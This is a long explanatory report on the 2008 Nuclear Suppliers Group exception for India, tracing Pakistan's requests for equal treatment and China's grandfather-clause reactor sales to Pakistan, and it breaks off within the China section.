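# How the nuclear trade exception for India affected Pakistan, China, Iran and the nonproliferation regime, and what it suggests for AI agreements

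## What was the India exception, and which rule did it set aside?

The India exception is a decision made by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of states that export nuclear goods, in Vienna on 6 September 2008. It allowed members to sell India reactors, fuel and related equipment for civilian use. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which most states have renounced such weapons. Since 1992 the group had in principle refused this trade to any country in India's position. The United States proposed the change, and much of the argument over it concerned other countries: what Pakistan would ask for, what China would do for Pakistan, how Iran would interpret it, and whether states that had kept the treaty's rules would still think them worth keeping. Negotiators of an agreement on artificial intelligence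 would face a similar choice if a powerful state stayed outside it.

### Two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

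The five promise not to hand weapons to anyone or help others to get them. The rest promise never to make or acquire them, and to let inspectors check. In return, all members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology agree to share it. All members also agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which falls mainly to the five, since only they have weapons to give up.

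India first exploded a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. The treaty is open to every state at any time, but India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Moving the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the approval of a majority of all members, including each of the five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections. Nobody expected that to happen. India could therefore stay out and keep its weapons, or give them up and join. Pakistan and Israel, the other two states that never signed, faced the same choice.

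### Safeguards on a whole country, and safeguards on a list

Inspectors count nuclear material, seal it, film it and check the records to detect any diversion to weapons. This work is called "safeguards", and how much it reveals depends on what the inspectors are allowed to examine.

Full-scope safeguards, also called comprehensive safeguards, cover all the nuclear material in a country. Article III of the treaty requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept them. Japan, for example, has a large nuclear industry, and all of its nuclear material is subject to inspection, so a hidden store of plutonium there would be a violation whatever its purpose.

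India's 2008 safeguards agreement is item-specific, which means it covers only the facilities, materials and equipment on an agreed list. The IAEA told its board that it had based the draft on the guidance for its older type of agreement, which predates the treaty's system. India decides which reactors to call civilian, and it can make plutonium for bombs in a reactor that is off the list without breaking any promise. Inspectors can therefore confirm that the listed plants are not being used for weapons, but they cannot account for all the nuclear material in the country.

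### The suppliers' club and its 1992 rule

India's 1974 nuclear test led the exporters to organise. India had extracted the plutonium for the device from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States, and both were supposed to be used only for peaceful purposes (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). In 1975, seven supplier states (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began to meet in London, and in 1978 a larger group published common guidelines for nuclear exports.

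The group says it has no formal secretariat or general budget, in an account of its work published in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member undertakes to apply them through its own export laws and decides its own licence applications, and nobody checks whether members apply the guidelines correctly. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block any change. That gives the guidelines some stability, but it also means that when the group makes an exception, every member has at least declined to block it.

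The NSG's 1978 guidelines required safeguards on what a supplier sold, but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme. A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference recommended that exporters require safeguards on the whole programme, known as full-scope safeguards, and the NSG adopted this rule in Warsaw in 1992. From then on, a non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept full-scope safeguards before an NSG member would sell it reactors, fuel or anything else on the group's "trigger list" of goods made specially for nuclear use. India, Pakistan and Israel counted as non-nuclear-weapon states because the NPT's 1967 cutoff applied here too, so the rule shut all three out of most nuclear trade.

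The rule had two gaps. A member could still supply what a reactor needed to run safely, and, under what diplomats call the grandfather clause, it could honour a supply agreement that predated the rule. According to Reitmann, Russia used both gaps to justify exports to India between the late 1990s and 2007, over the objections of other members, and China invoked the grandfather clause in 2004 for reactors in Pakistan. The rule had therefore already weakened for both India and Pakistan before anyone proposed an exception to it.

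### How the rule became part of the treaty's bargain

Whether the 2008 decision broke the NPT depends on how one reads Article III.2, which bars members from providing nuclear material or equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under "the safeguards required by this Article". That phrase could mean full-scope safeguards, which Article III requires of members. But in the early 1970s a committee of exporters chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger agreed on a narrower reading. It asked buyers outside the treaty for safeguards on the goods themselves and on the material that passed through them, and for a pledge not to divert that material to weapons. On this reading, a member could sell India a reactor under item-specific safeguards without breaking the treaty.

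After 1992, the obstacle was therefore the NSG's guideline, a political commitment among exporters. It gained wider support in 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely and also adopted the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (1995). In paragraph 12, they agreed that new nuclear supply to non-nuclear-weapon states should require, "as a necessary precondition", full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition.

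Two other paragraphs show what the members hoped to gain from the supply condition. Paragraph 1 called on countries outside the treaty to join, particularly those running facilities that inspectors could not visit, and paragraph 16 promised preferential treatment in peaceful nuclear cooperation to non-nuclear-weapon states inside it. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, describes the supply condition as an attempt to pressure Israel, India and Pakistan. The condition also reassured the states that had renounced nuclear weapons. They had just made that commitment permanent, and they now had a pledge that countries which had not made it would not get the same access to nuclear technology.

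Paragraph 12 uses the word "should", and a conference decision is not a treaty amendment. Defenders of the India exception could therefore fairly say that it broke no law, while critics could fairly say that it went back on a promise made in the same month as the treaty's indefinite extension. The predictions about how treaty members would react are based almost entirely on that promise.

### What the 2008 decision allowed, and what India promised

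The decision is short. The NSG's chair sent it to the IAEA, which circulated it to its member states as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). In it the 45 governments then in the group took note of seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest, in phases, and declaring them to the IAEA
- concluding the safeguards agreement for those civilian facilities, which the IAEA's board had approved on 1 August 2008
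- committing to an Additional Protocol (a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access) for the same facilities
- refraining from transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two routes to bomb material, to states that lacked it
- setting up effective national export controls
- bringing its export lists into line with the NSG's and committing to follow the group's guidelines
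- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, and standing ready to work towards a fissile material cutoff treaty, a proposed ban on producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons.

Because of these steps, the members set aside, for India only, the paragraph of their guidelines that contained the full-scope condition. They could now transfer trigger-list items to India for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, provided the transfer met all the other guidelines. They also lifted the matching restriction on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

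The exception did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT or a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), though the group's chair would consult India about changes to the guidelines. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India stayed under the existing guideline that members "should exercise restraint". Some governments had wanted to ban these sales outright. Arms Control Today reported that the United States talked them out of it, helped by a separate negotiation in which members expected to make NPT membership a condition for all such transfers. The NSG tightened its guidelines on these transfers in 2011, according to its publication *The History of the NSG*.

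For critics, the bargain's weakest point was what would happen if India conducted another nuclear test. India's seven steps include a testing moratorium, but no clause ends the trade if India breaks it. A member that thinks "circumstances have arisen which require consultations" may call a meeting, and the group will then act under paragraph 16 of its guidelines. That paragraph covers nuclear tests by a recipient and provides for members to meet and decide by consensus whether to end cooperation, according to the Pacific Forum (2019), a policy institute in Honolulu. One supplier with contracts to protect could therefore block a collective cutoff, though individual governments remained free to stop their own sales. In a statement on the day the exception was adopted, Japan called an end to trade the "logical consequence" of a test, and most of the other governments that made statements took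 the same position.

The Congressional Research Service judged in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* that the decision left nuclear commerce with India almost entirely to individual governments. But the NSG's members agreed to report their approved transfers to one another at each annual meeting, and the NSG says they have done so ever since.

### Four predictions, and the replies

The debate over the deal's consequences lasted from July 2005, when the United States and India announced their plan for civil nuclear cooperation, until the Nuclear Suppliers Group voted on the exception. Critics predicted four consequences.

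The most common forecast was that Pakistan would claim equal treatment. Early American press comment, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarised in *Pakistan certain to demand similar concessions*, treated this as a foregone conclusion. Leonard Spector, a nonproliferation specialist at the Monterey Institute, warned that if Washington opened the door for India, many other countries would probably walk through it. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argued that foreign fuel for India's power reactors would free its scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would "follow suit" (Kimball 2008). His prediction was about Pakistan's weapons programme, so it could come true even if Pakistan never asked for a reactor.

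**China would supply Pakistan.** In October 2005 China's official *People's Daily* warned that if the United States made a nuclear exception for India, other powers would do the same for their friends (quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Responds to the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*). This may have been a forecast or a statement of intent. Spector also said that China was "already thinking" of selling Pakistan more reactors, and Makhijani, in *Press Statement of Arjun Makhijani on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, pointed out that China was building there at the time. These two remarks support the critics less than they seem to, because a sale already under way in 2005 can hardly be a result of a decision made in 2008.

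**Critics expected Iran to cite the deal as a double standard.** Iran is a treaty member, and the dispute over its enrichment programme was then on its way to the UN Security Council. Iran had already accused Washington and New Delhi of double standards when Inter Press Service's *India Deal Makes US a Nuclear Proliferator* (2006) forecast that it would press the charge at the Council. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman quoted in Gill's opinion piece *Nukes for India*, argued that the United States could not deny enrichment technology to a country that had signed the treaty while exempting one that had refused to sign. A Chinese commentary of the period expected the double standard to complicate diplomacy with North Korea as well.

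**Treaty members would lose commitment.** The *New York Times*, in the comment that Dawn relayed, thought this was the main danger, greater than any effect on Pakistan, Iran or North Korea. It feared that India's terms might tempt countries able to build nuclear weapons, among them Japan, Brazil and South Korea, to do so, especially if the crises over Iran and North Korea got out of hand. Kimball made the milder claim that the exception eroded the credibility of the principle that only states meeting the common standard get the trade. The two claims need very different evidence. A new weapons programme in Brazil would be hard to miss, but a loss of credibility might show only in a government's reluctance to accept further obligations.

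Defenders of the exception mainly replied that India was a special case, so no other country could use the exception as a precedent. When critics said Pakistan would want the same treatment, President George W. Bush answered that Pakistan and India were different countries. India's external affairs minister gave the fullest official account of its record the day before the vote, in a statement that the NSG's decision refers to. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) calls that record "impeccable", citing a 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction and a full system of export controls. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh used the same word the next day in *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, published by Outlook India.

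The adjective is hard to accept as a description of India's whole nuclear history, given the source of the plutonium for its 1974 test. Kimball cited India's breaches of its peaceful-use agreements as a reason to distrust its new promises. Mukherjee's evidence concerned India's exports, and there the contrast with Pakistan is real. Reitmann notes that criticism of Pakistan's proliferation record has been one of the obstacles to its joining the NSG.

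A second reply was that partial inclusion was better than exclusion. The American government made this case in a fact sheet, which the New Zealand site Scoop published as *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*. According to the fact sheet, India's steps would place more than 65 per cent of its reactors under safeguards and had brought the country "closer to the nonproliferation mainstream". On this view, thirty-four years of isolation had not disarmed India, and inspecting two-thirds of its reactors was better than inspecting fewer. Kimball answered that India's voluntary pledges fell short of the legal obligations of treaty members. India had not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, which 179 countries had, and it was still making bomb material. The reactors not under safeguards could still serve the weapons programme, so the value of the inspections depended on how much those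 reactors could produce.

Nicholas Burns, the American undersecretary of state who led the negotiations with India, used Iran to defend the agreement. He told reporters that it showed "outlaw regimes such as Iran" that responsible behaviour would not bring penalties, Inter Press Service reported. Iran could answer that it had signed the treaty and India had not. Burns judged states by their conduct, while the critics judged them by whether they had accepted the common rules. Governments that looked at conduct would learn little about their own prospects from an exception for India, but for those that looked at the rules, any exception would matter, whoever received it. The NSG did not settle which standard applied, since it named one country and published no criteria that another could try to meet.

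### What counts as a precedent effect

By April 2010 some critics thought events had proved them right, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote in *Double Standards & Pakistan's Quest for Nuclear Power* (2010) that their "worst fears" were becoming reality. But the exception may not have caused these events. Pakistan, China and Iran all had long-standing aims of their own in 2008, and they could conveniently cite the American favour to India when pursuing those aims.

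A precedent effect is a change in what other states demand, do or accept that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the exception. Establishing one requires three things.

To count as an effect of the exception, a policy has to have changed after it. China's earlier reactor work in Pakistan therefore matters a great deal in judging its later sales, which may have continued an existing policy. Governments could see the decision coming from July 2005, so some may have reacted early, but a change in the three years before the exception counts only if the government tied it to the coming decision.

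The change also has to be linked to the exception. The best evidence is a government basing a specific demand on India's terms, or a supplier using the Indian case to justify a specific sale. A complaint in a speech is weaker evidence. Iran, for example, was alleging double standards before any exception existed and could easily repeat the allegation afterwards. Evidence that the argument led to a favorable vote, a concession or a softer resolution would count for more.

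Finally, no other explanation should account for the change better. This is the hardest condition to test, because nobody can rerun the years after 2008 without the exception. Pakistan would still have feared India's conventional army, China would still have wanted a strategic partner and an export market, and the non-nuclear states would still have had their old grievance over disarmament. Where one of these motives is enough to explain what a government did, the exception gave that government an excuse. In some cases it may also have had a small effect on the timing of a step or the terms on which others tolerated it. Such a partial effect counts if the evidence can separate it from the other causes.

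## What did Pakistan ask for, and what did it get?

Pakistan asked the American government for India's terms in 2005, 2006, 2010 and 2015, and never received them. The first request came before India had its exception. The Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan (2015), in *What a U.S.-Pakistan Nuclear Deal Could Mean for India*, dates Pakistan's hopes to July 2005, when President Bush and Prime Minister Singh announced their plan. He writes that Pakistan opposed the deal while demanding the same one for itself. The two positions were compatible. If India was going to have nuclear trade, Pakistan wanted it too, and if Pakistan could not have it, the next best result was for India to go without.

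### Requests from 2005 to 2010

By December 2005 Pakistan had raised its access to nuclear technology with Washington and was also asking the IAEA for help. Unnamed sources in Dawn's *Fair treatment sought on N-technology access* (2005) said it wanted the agency to use its influence with the Bush administration and other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan's practical reasons were that it expected to need 8,800 megawatts of electricity by 2030 and wanted nuclear technology for a programme to reclaim 25,000 acres of waterlogged and saline land. But the same sources also made an argument based on Pakistan's rivalry with India, that Western countries should treat the two equally to keep the region in equilibrium.

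By this account, IAEA officials were sympathetic and agreed that the United States should support Pakistan's energy plans as it was supporting India's. But the agency does not set the suppliers' rules, so it could not open nuclear trade to Pakistan. India still needed the approval of the US Congress, and the sources thought the delay would give Pakistan time to gather support.

Pakistan asked again in March 2006, and President Bush publicly refused while visiting the country. Standing next to General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, he said that India and Pakistan had different needs and histories, and that American strategy would take account of this. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United States, describes the episode in his 2015 written testimony to Congress, the Hudson Institute's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Pakistan*.

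Pakistan also approached France. On 15 May 2009, eight months after the NSG approved the exception for India, Presidents Nicolas Sarkozy and Asif Ali Zardari announced that their countries would cooperate on nuclear energy. Pakistan's foreign ministry said France had undertaken to supply civilian nuclear technology, and the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, called this a significant development. French officials said they had agreed only to help make Pakistan's civilian plants safer, under IAEA safeguards. According to early reports, Sarkozy wanted a deal for Pakistan like India's, but his spokesman soon lowered expectations, and in November a French official said France had "no intention" of pursuing one. The NSG's guidelines already allowed safety supplies, so France was offering Pakistan little that required an exception.

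The Obama administration was more willing to listen than its predecessor. It needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, which Pakistan appeared to think gave it considerable leverage, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In February 2010 Haqqani, then ambassador, said that talks on nuclear cooperation were under way and that Pakistan wanted an agreement like India's. Pakistan also sent American officials a 56-page document repeating its request for support, according to the hearing record *Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Pakistan* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2015). On 24 and 25 March Qureshi, the army chief and the head of intelligence met Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in Washington for what the two governments called a strategic dialogue.

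The American ambassador in Islamabad, Anne Patterson, had said beforehand that the two sides were beginning to discuss nuclear power and get past concerns about Pakistan's record. In Washington, Clinton and Richard Holbrooke, the special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, said only that they would consider Pakistani proposals and promised no support, according to the Electricity Forum's *U.S. noncommittal on Pakistan's nuclear desires*. Holbrooke also declined to discuss whether the United States would formally recognise Pakistan as a nuclear weapons state. Daniel Markey, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw "zero chance" of an India-style deal because neither Congress nor the NSG would accept it, and the talks produced no agreement.

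### The case for equal treatment

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and are both outside the NPT. The NSG's rule treated them alike until the group exempted India by name. To Pakistanis this looks like discrimination, and they are right that the two countries were in the same legal position.

*A Normal Nuclear Pakistan* (Dalton and Krepon, 2015), a study for two Washington research institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and the Stimson Center, reports two further Pakistani arguments. The first is that unequal treatment will make the nuclear competition in South Asia less stable, since India will have less reason to accept limits. The second is that the world's nuclear rules will stay abnormal as long as they leave out a state with Pakistan's arsenal. Brigadier General Zahir Kazmi, a senior official in the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, wrote, "It is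 the nonproliferation regime that must be normalized, not Pakistan."

Pakistan could also point to its conduct, the test that Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, had applied to India. It passed a law on weapons-related exports in 2004 that Dalton and Krepon call exemplary, set up an export control division in its foreign ministry and began screening its nuclear scientists and technicians. Its imported research and power reactors were already under IAEA safeguards, while India kept eight large power reactors outside them. India also negotiated an Additional Protocol that leaves out several standard provisions. So in 2015 Pakistan was not obviously behind India on the steps for which the NSG had rewarded India.

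### Why the United States refused

The greatest obstacle to Pakistan's request was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who helped set up the country's uranium enrichment programme in the 1970s and from the 1980s offered the technology to buyers abroad through a secret network. In 2004 he confessed to supplying enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had also passed weapon design documents to Libya. President Musharraf pardoned him, kept him under house arrest and did not let IAEA investigators interview him.

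Pakistan's government has always said that Khan acted on his own. Dalton and Krepon find this easier to believe about Libya, and perhaps Iran, than about North Korea, where Pakistan received missile technology in return. Whether he acted alone affects the value of the 2004 reforms, because better export controls can stop a rogue scientist but are less reassuring if senior officials approved the sales.

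Pakistanis reply that India's record is not clean either. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani army officer quoted in Haqqani's testimony, says Pakistan's strategists hold as a core belief that India "gets away with" breaking nonproliferation norms. India's 1974 test, which misused Canadian and American supplies, is a good example. Henry Sokolski, an American critic of the India deal, told Congress that India had also separated the plutonium for the test in a plant of American design.

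Still, India misused imports to build its own bomb, while Khan helped three other governments work towards theirs. An exporters' group meant to stop the technology from spreading has reason to find Khan's sales more alarming.

The NSG's members also had reasons for favouring India that had little to do with nonproliferation. Dalton and Krepon point to the size of the Indian market, which promised work for reactor builders, and to the American hope that India would balance the rise of China. Indian-Americans and companies expecting business in India also lobbied Congress. Pakistan had none of these advantages. It was an ally of China, and it could afford a nuclear power plant only with easy credit, which only China was willing to offer. Pakistan could therefore have kept tightening its export controls for years without gaining the advantages that had won suppliers over to India.

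### The 2015 proposals

In June 2015 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Aizaz Ahmad Chaudhry, made the request again in Washington, at a working group he co-chaired with Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control. Pakistan called access to civilian nuclear technology a "socioeconomic imperative", according to The Express Tribune's *Islamabad asks US for access to civilian nuclear technology* (2015). Saira Bano, writing for the Stimson Center, described the request as another demand for an India-style agreement and the American response as noncommittal. In a joint statement, however, the United States supported "continued outreach" to integrate Pakistan into the nonproliferation regime.

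In October the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the Obama administration was exploring a more definite arrangement, in which Pakistan would restrict its weapons and delivery systems to what it needed against India's nuclear threat and the United States might in return support an eventual NSG waiver. The *New York Times* reported that the administration feared Pakistan was about to deploy a small battlefield nuclear weapon, which would be much harder to guard than larger ones. On 19 October Pakistan's foreign office said that "no deal" was under discussion.

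Commentators connected these reports with the study by Dalton and Krepon, which had appeared in late August. It listed five steps for Pakistan to consider:

- replacing "full spectrum" deterrence, which relies on nuclear weapons to prevent even limited Indian attacks, with "strategic" deterrence, which reserves them for preventing nuclear attack and major conventional war
- limiting its short-range nuclear weapons, such as the 60-kilometre Nasr missile, and not deploying them near likely battlefields
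- lifting its veto on talks about a fissile material cutoff treaty, and reducing or ending its production of bomb material
- formally separating its civilian and military facilities, preferably with its enrichment plants placed under safeguards to make reactor fuel for sale
- signing the treaty that bans nuclear tests without waiting for India to sign.

The steps would leave Pakistan some protection. It would keep its arsenal, which the study estimated at about 120 warheads, and its option of using them first. It could agree to store its Nasr missiles at least 100 kilometres from the border on condition that India did not deploy similar weapons there, and reserve the right to test if India tested.

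Mohan presented these steps as possible American demands, but Dalton and Krepon proposed that Pakistan take them on its own. They argued that Pakistan could not negotiate its way to acceptance, because it bargained with Washington over military aid but never over nuclear weapons. Pakistan would have to decide for itself that it had enough weapons to deter India, and stop competing. That would strengthen its case for joining the NSG and put pressure on India to match its steps. They also opposed giving Pakistan the same terms as India, arguing that the first exception had weakened nonproliferation norms and a second would weaken them further.

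Pakistan had several reasons to say no, and the study acknowledged most of them. Its generals relied on nuclear weapons to make up for India's larger conventional forces, and only the generals could change that policy. Officials rejected as discriminatory any step that India had not also been asked to take. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said before his October visit to Washington that Pakistan's position on its nuclear programme "cannot be compromised", and recalled that he had ordered the 1998 tests against American wishes.

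"Normal" nuclear status was also not very attractive to Pakistan. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in 2014 that most Pakistanis did not believe it would make the country safer, particularly if India did not have to sign the test ban and stop making bomb material. He added that Pakistan already had nuclear cooperation with China and was unlikely to get similar help from anyone else, even inside the NSG.

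Pakistani commentators disputed both the premises and the advice of Dalton and Krepon's *A Normal Nuclear Pakistan*. The study had projected an arsenal of nearly 350 weapons within ten years. South Asian Voices' *A Pakistani's Response to A Normal Nuclear Pakistan* objected that this was only what Pakistan could build, and denied that the armed forces were diverting money from social programmes. Asghar's *Rethinking nuclear Pakistan* (2015) argued that Pakistan could count as a normal nuclear state if other governments understood that its security needs ruled out open-ended support for nonproliferation goals. Asghar was asking for acceptance without the limits that Dalton and Krepon thought would earn it.

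### The House hearing of December 2015

On 8 December 2015 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard four witnesses on a possible nuclear deal with Pakistan, and none of them recommended one. Brad Sherman, a Democratic member who favoured talking to Pakistan, saw no chance that Congress would approve such an agreement.

Haqqani, by now a private scholar and a critic of Pakistan's army, told the members that Pakistan's leaders wanted a deal only for parity with India. He compared the rivalry to Belgium trying to match France or Germany. He said American officials had once assured Congress that aid and F-16s would stop Pakistan from building the bomb, and that expecting a nuclear deal to limit its arsenal was just as unrealistic. His view carries some weight because he had made the request himself as ambassador in 2010, though his quarrel with the army may have influenced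 it.

Markey, by then at Johns Hopkins University, explained that Pakistan would not accept a cap because India was building up its forces with China in mind as well as Pakistan. Forces large enough to deal with China would always look threatening to Pakistan. He also thought that nuclear talks would distract from more urgent American concerns, such as Pakistan's failure to act against Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the November 2008 Mumbai attacks.

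Sokolski opposed the India deal too, and expected a second exception to lead to more demands. He said India would object to a waiver for Pakistan, Pakistan would still want everything India had, and Israel would probably ask for similar treatment. He reported that Senator Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had recently called his own vote for the India deal a mistake. Sokolski also questioned whether reactors would do much for Pakistan's electricity supply, since only about half the population could connect to the grid.

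George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment was the witness most worried about what would happen if the United States refused Pakistan a deal. He asked what incentive Pakistan would have to behave differently if it faced isolation forever. But he did not expect a deal either. The agreement with India set no limit on India's bomb material, arsenal or missiles. Pakistan wanted the same freedom, and the United States would never offer it. He thought reactor sales could not make up for this, because Pakistan knew it could not afford the reactors.

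Perkovich had identified how the exception made later bargaining harder. Because India had received its terms without limiting its weapons, any limit on Pakistan's weapons would look unequal, however sensible. The United States could not easily offer Pakistan more trade in return for more restraint, since Pakistan mainly wanted equal status.

### Pakistan's requests in 2025 and 2026

Relations between Pakistan and the United States improved in 2025, and the reported agenda was mainly economic. Dawn's *Pakistan, US explore ways to develop ‘economically entrenched strategic partnership’* notes that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif and the army chief, Asim Munir, met President Trump at the White House in September. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the warmer relationship would not come at India's expense. When Sharif met Rubio in February 2026, they discussed critical minerals, energy,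 counter-terrorism and American investment, according to a State Department statement reported in IntelliNews' *Pakistani PM holds talks with Rubio after Washington summit* (2026). Pakistan's lobbying contract in Washington had a separate section on minerals, according to The News' *Pakistan pushes defence, economic interests in US*. In December 2025, the United States pledged $1.25 billion for a copper and gold mine in Balochistan.

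A civil nuclear agreement is not among these reported topics. Pakistan may not have dropped the request, since "energy" could include reactors and diplomats may have raised the subject in private. But the request seems less prominent than it was in 2010 or 2015, even though Pakistan gained a new claim on American goodwill by mediating between the United States and Iran, as it was doing in April 2026. Chatham House's *What does Pakistan gain from its Iran–US diplomacy?* (2026) discussed Pakistan's hopes of a return mainly in economic terms and warned that they might be misplaced.

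### An old demand with a new object

Pakistan wanted parity with India long before 2005. Haqqani argues that American aid had kept this ambition alive since the 1950s. Mohan cites Pakistan's demand for a nuclear restraint agreement that would have bound both countries. Pakistan also had a long-standing rule of taking nuclear initiatives only in step with India. Its interest in foreign nuclear plants also predated 2005. In 1976 France agreed to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, then cancelled the sale under American pressure.

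Pakistan's request for a waiver and an American cooperation agreement on India's terms was new. While the suppliers' rule shut out both countries, Pakistan could complain about the rule but not about an American offer to exempt India. It made the request within months of the July 2005 announcement, in response to the plan that led to the exception. Its need for electricity explains the request much less well, because it could not afford American reactors and China was already building reactors for it on credit. The specific request was therefore a precedent effect, but Pakistan's underlying wish for equality with India was not.

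Critics were right that Pakistan would ask, but the American government found it easier to refuse than some of them had feared. This was largely because Pakistan had Khan's sales on its record, little money to spend on reactors and no major power except China to argue for it. An outsider with a clean export record and a large market could have made the same fairness argument, and suppliers would have had fewer other reasons to refuse.

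## Did the exception lead China to sell Pakistan more reactors?

China sold Pakistan two power reactors before the India exception and has sold it five since. China was already building reactors in Pakistan in the 1990s, and Pakistan kept asking for more, so the exception does not explain why China wanted to sell them. But it probably influenced when China went ahead, and it left the United States in a weak position to object. China relied on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's grandfather clause, which lets a supplier complete deals older than its own commitment to the group's rules, and never asked the group for an exception for Pakistan. Russia had already set a precedent for stretching that clause.

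### How the grandfather clause works

*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) quotes the clause, under which the full-scope condition "does not apply to agreements or contracts drawn up prior to April 3, 1992". For a government that joined later, the cutoff is the date it accepted the guidelines, so China's is in 2004.

A supplier that wants to sell a reactor to a country without full-scope safeguards can claim that the sale is grandfathered under an older agreement with the buyer. The supplier decides for itself whether the agreement covers the sale, tells the other members, and issues its own export licence. The other members can ask questions or object, but they do not vote on the claim, whereas an exception like India's needs every member's consent.

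The wording does not settle how specific the older document must be. A contract names a plant and a price, while a cooperation agreement between governments may commit them to little more than working together on nuclear power. If a cooperation agreement is enough, a supplier can keep selling new reactors under it for decades, but if only a contract counts, the privilege ends when the supplier finishes the last plant it had contracted to build.

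The phrase "agreements or contracts" gives the looser reading some support. But that reading would let any member with an old enough agreement ignore the rule indefinitely, which can hardly have been the purpose in 1992. The United States took the stricter view. According to *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, by the Indian scholar Arun Vishwanathan, the members agreed in 2006 that anyone making such a claim in future would have to produce documents, such as a commercial contract.

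### Russia's sales to India before 2008

Russia tested the clause in the late 1990s, when it planned to build power reactors for India at Kudankulam. It said its 1988 cooperation agreement with India covered the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement included a commercial contract for these reactors. Russia provided none and went ahead.

In 2001 Russia also sent India fuel for two reactors that the United States had supplied decades earlier at Tarapur, near Mumbai. This time it relied on the rule's other gap, which in exceptional cases lets a member supply what an existing plant needs to run safely. Hibbs writes that almost every other member thought the shipment broke the guidelines. Their view is understandable, since a reactor that runs out of fuel normally just shuts down. Russia suspended the supply in 2004.

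In 2006 Russia made the same claim for the same plant, met little opposition and shipped the fuel. The main change was in American policy. In July 2005 President Bush had promised India to work with other governments to adjust the international rules, and the promise included "expeditious consideration of fuel supplies" for Tarapur, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-288*.

The two Tarapur shipments are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the supplier, the buyer, the plant and the legal argument were the same both times. Nearly all the other members objected to the first shipment, but they acquiesced to the second. The exception did not yet exist, but the American promise to seek one had already made the group more tolerant. Tarapur was already an awkward case before that, though. France, and later China, had supplied its fuel after the United States stopped.

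### What China told the suppliers in 2004

China and Pakistan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1986, and in 1991 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) contracted to build a 325-megawatt reactor, Chashma-1, in Pakistan's Punjab province. Besides this public cooperation, China had given Pakistan weapons-grade uranium and warhead designs, according to Sharad Joshi, who wrote about the reactor sales in 2011 for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Most of China's nuclear and missile assistance to Pakistan dates from the 1980s and 1990s.

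China applied to join the NSG in 2004 with American support. Some members of Congress were uneasy, and a House committee held a hearing on 18 May to question it (Congressional Research Service, 2006). One speaker objected that, despite Pakistan's reckless proliferation record, China had a "declared intention" to provide it "with yet another power installation" (U.S. House of Representatives, hearing record). The installation was Chashma-2. China told the NSG that its existing agreement with Pakistan covered the reactor, and the members let the claim stand.

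The most detailed public account of China's declaration is a written answer that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice gave to Senator Richard Lugar in April 2006, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006). According to Rice, China had disclosed that it would continue three kinds of cooperation under the grandfather clause:

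- fuel and lifetime support for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2
- heavy water and safety services for the older power reactor at Karachi, a plant of Canadian design
- fuel and safety services for two research reactors.

Lugar had asked whether the India deal might lead China to seek more reactor sales to Pakistan. Rice answered that the administration knew of no such plans. She said China would need the NSG's consent to supply more reactors, and she did not believe the members would give it.

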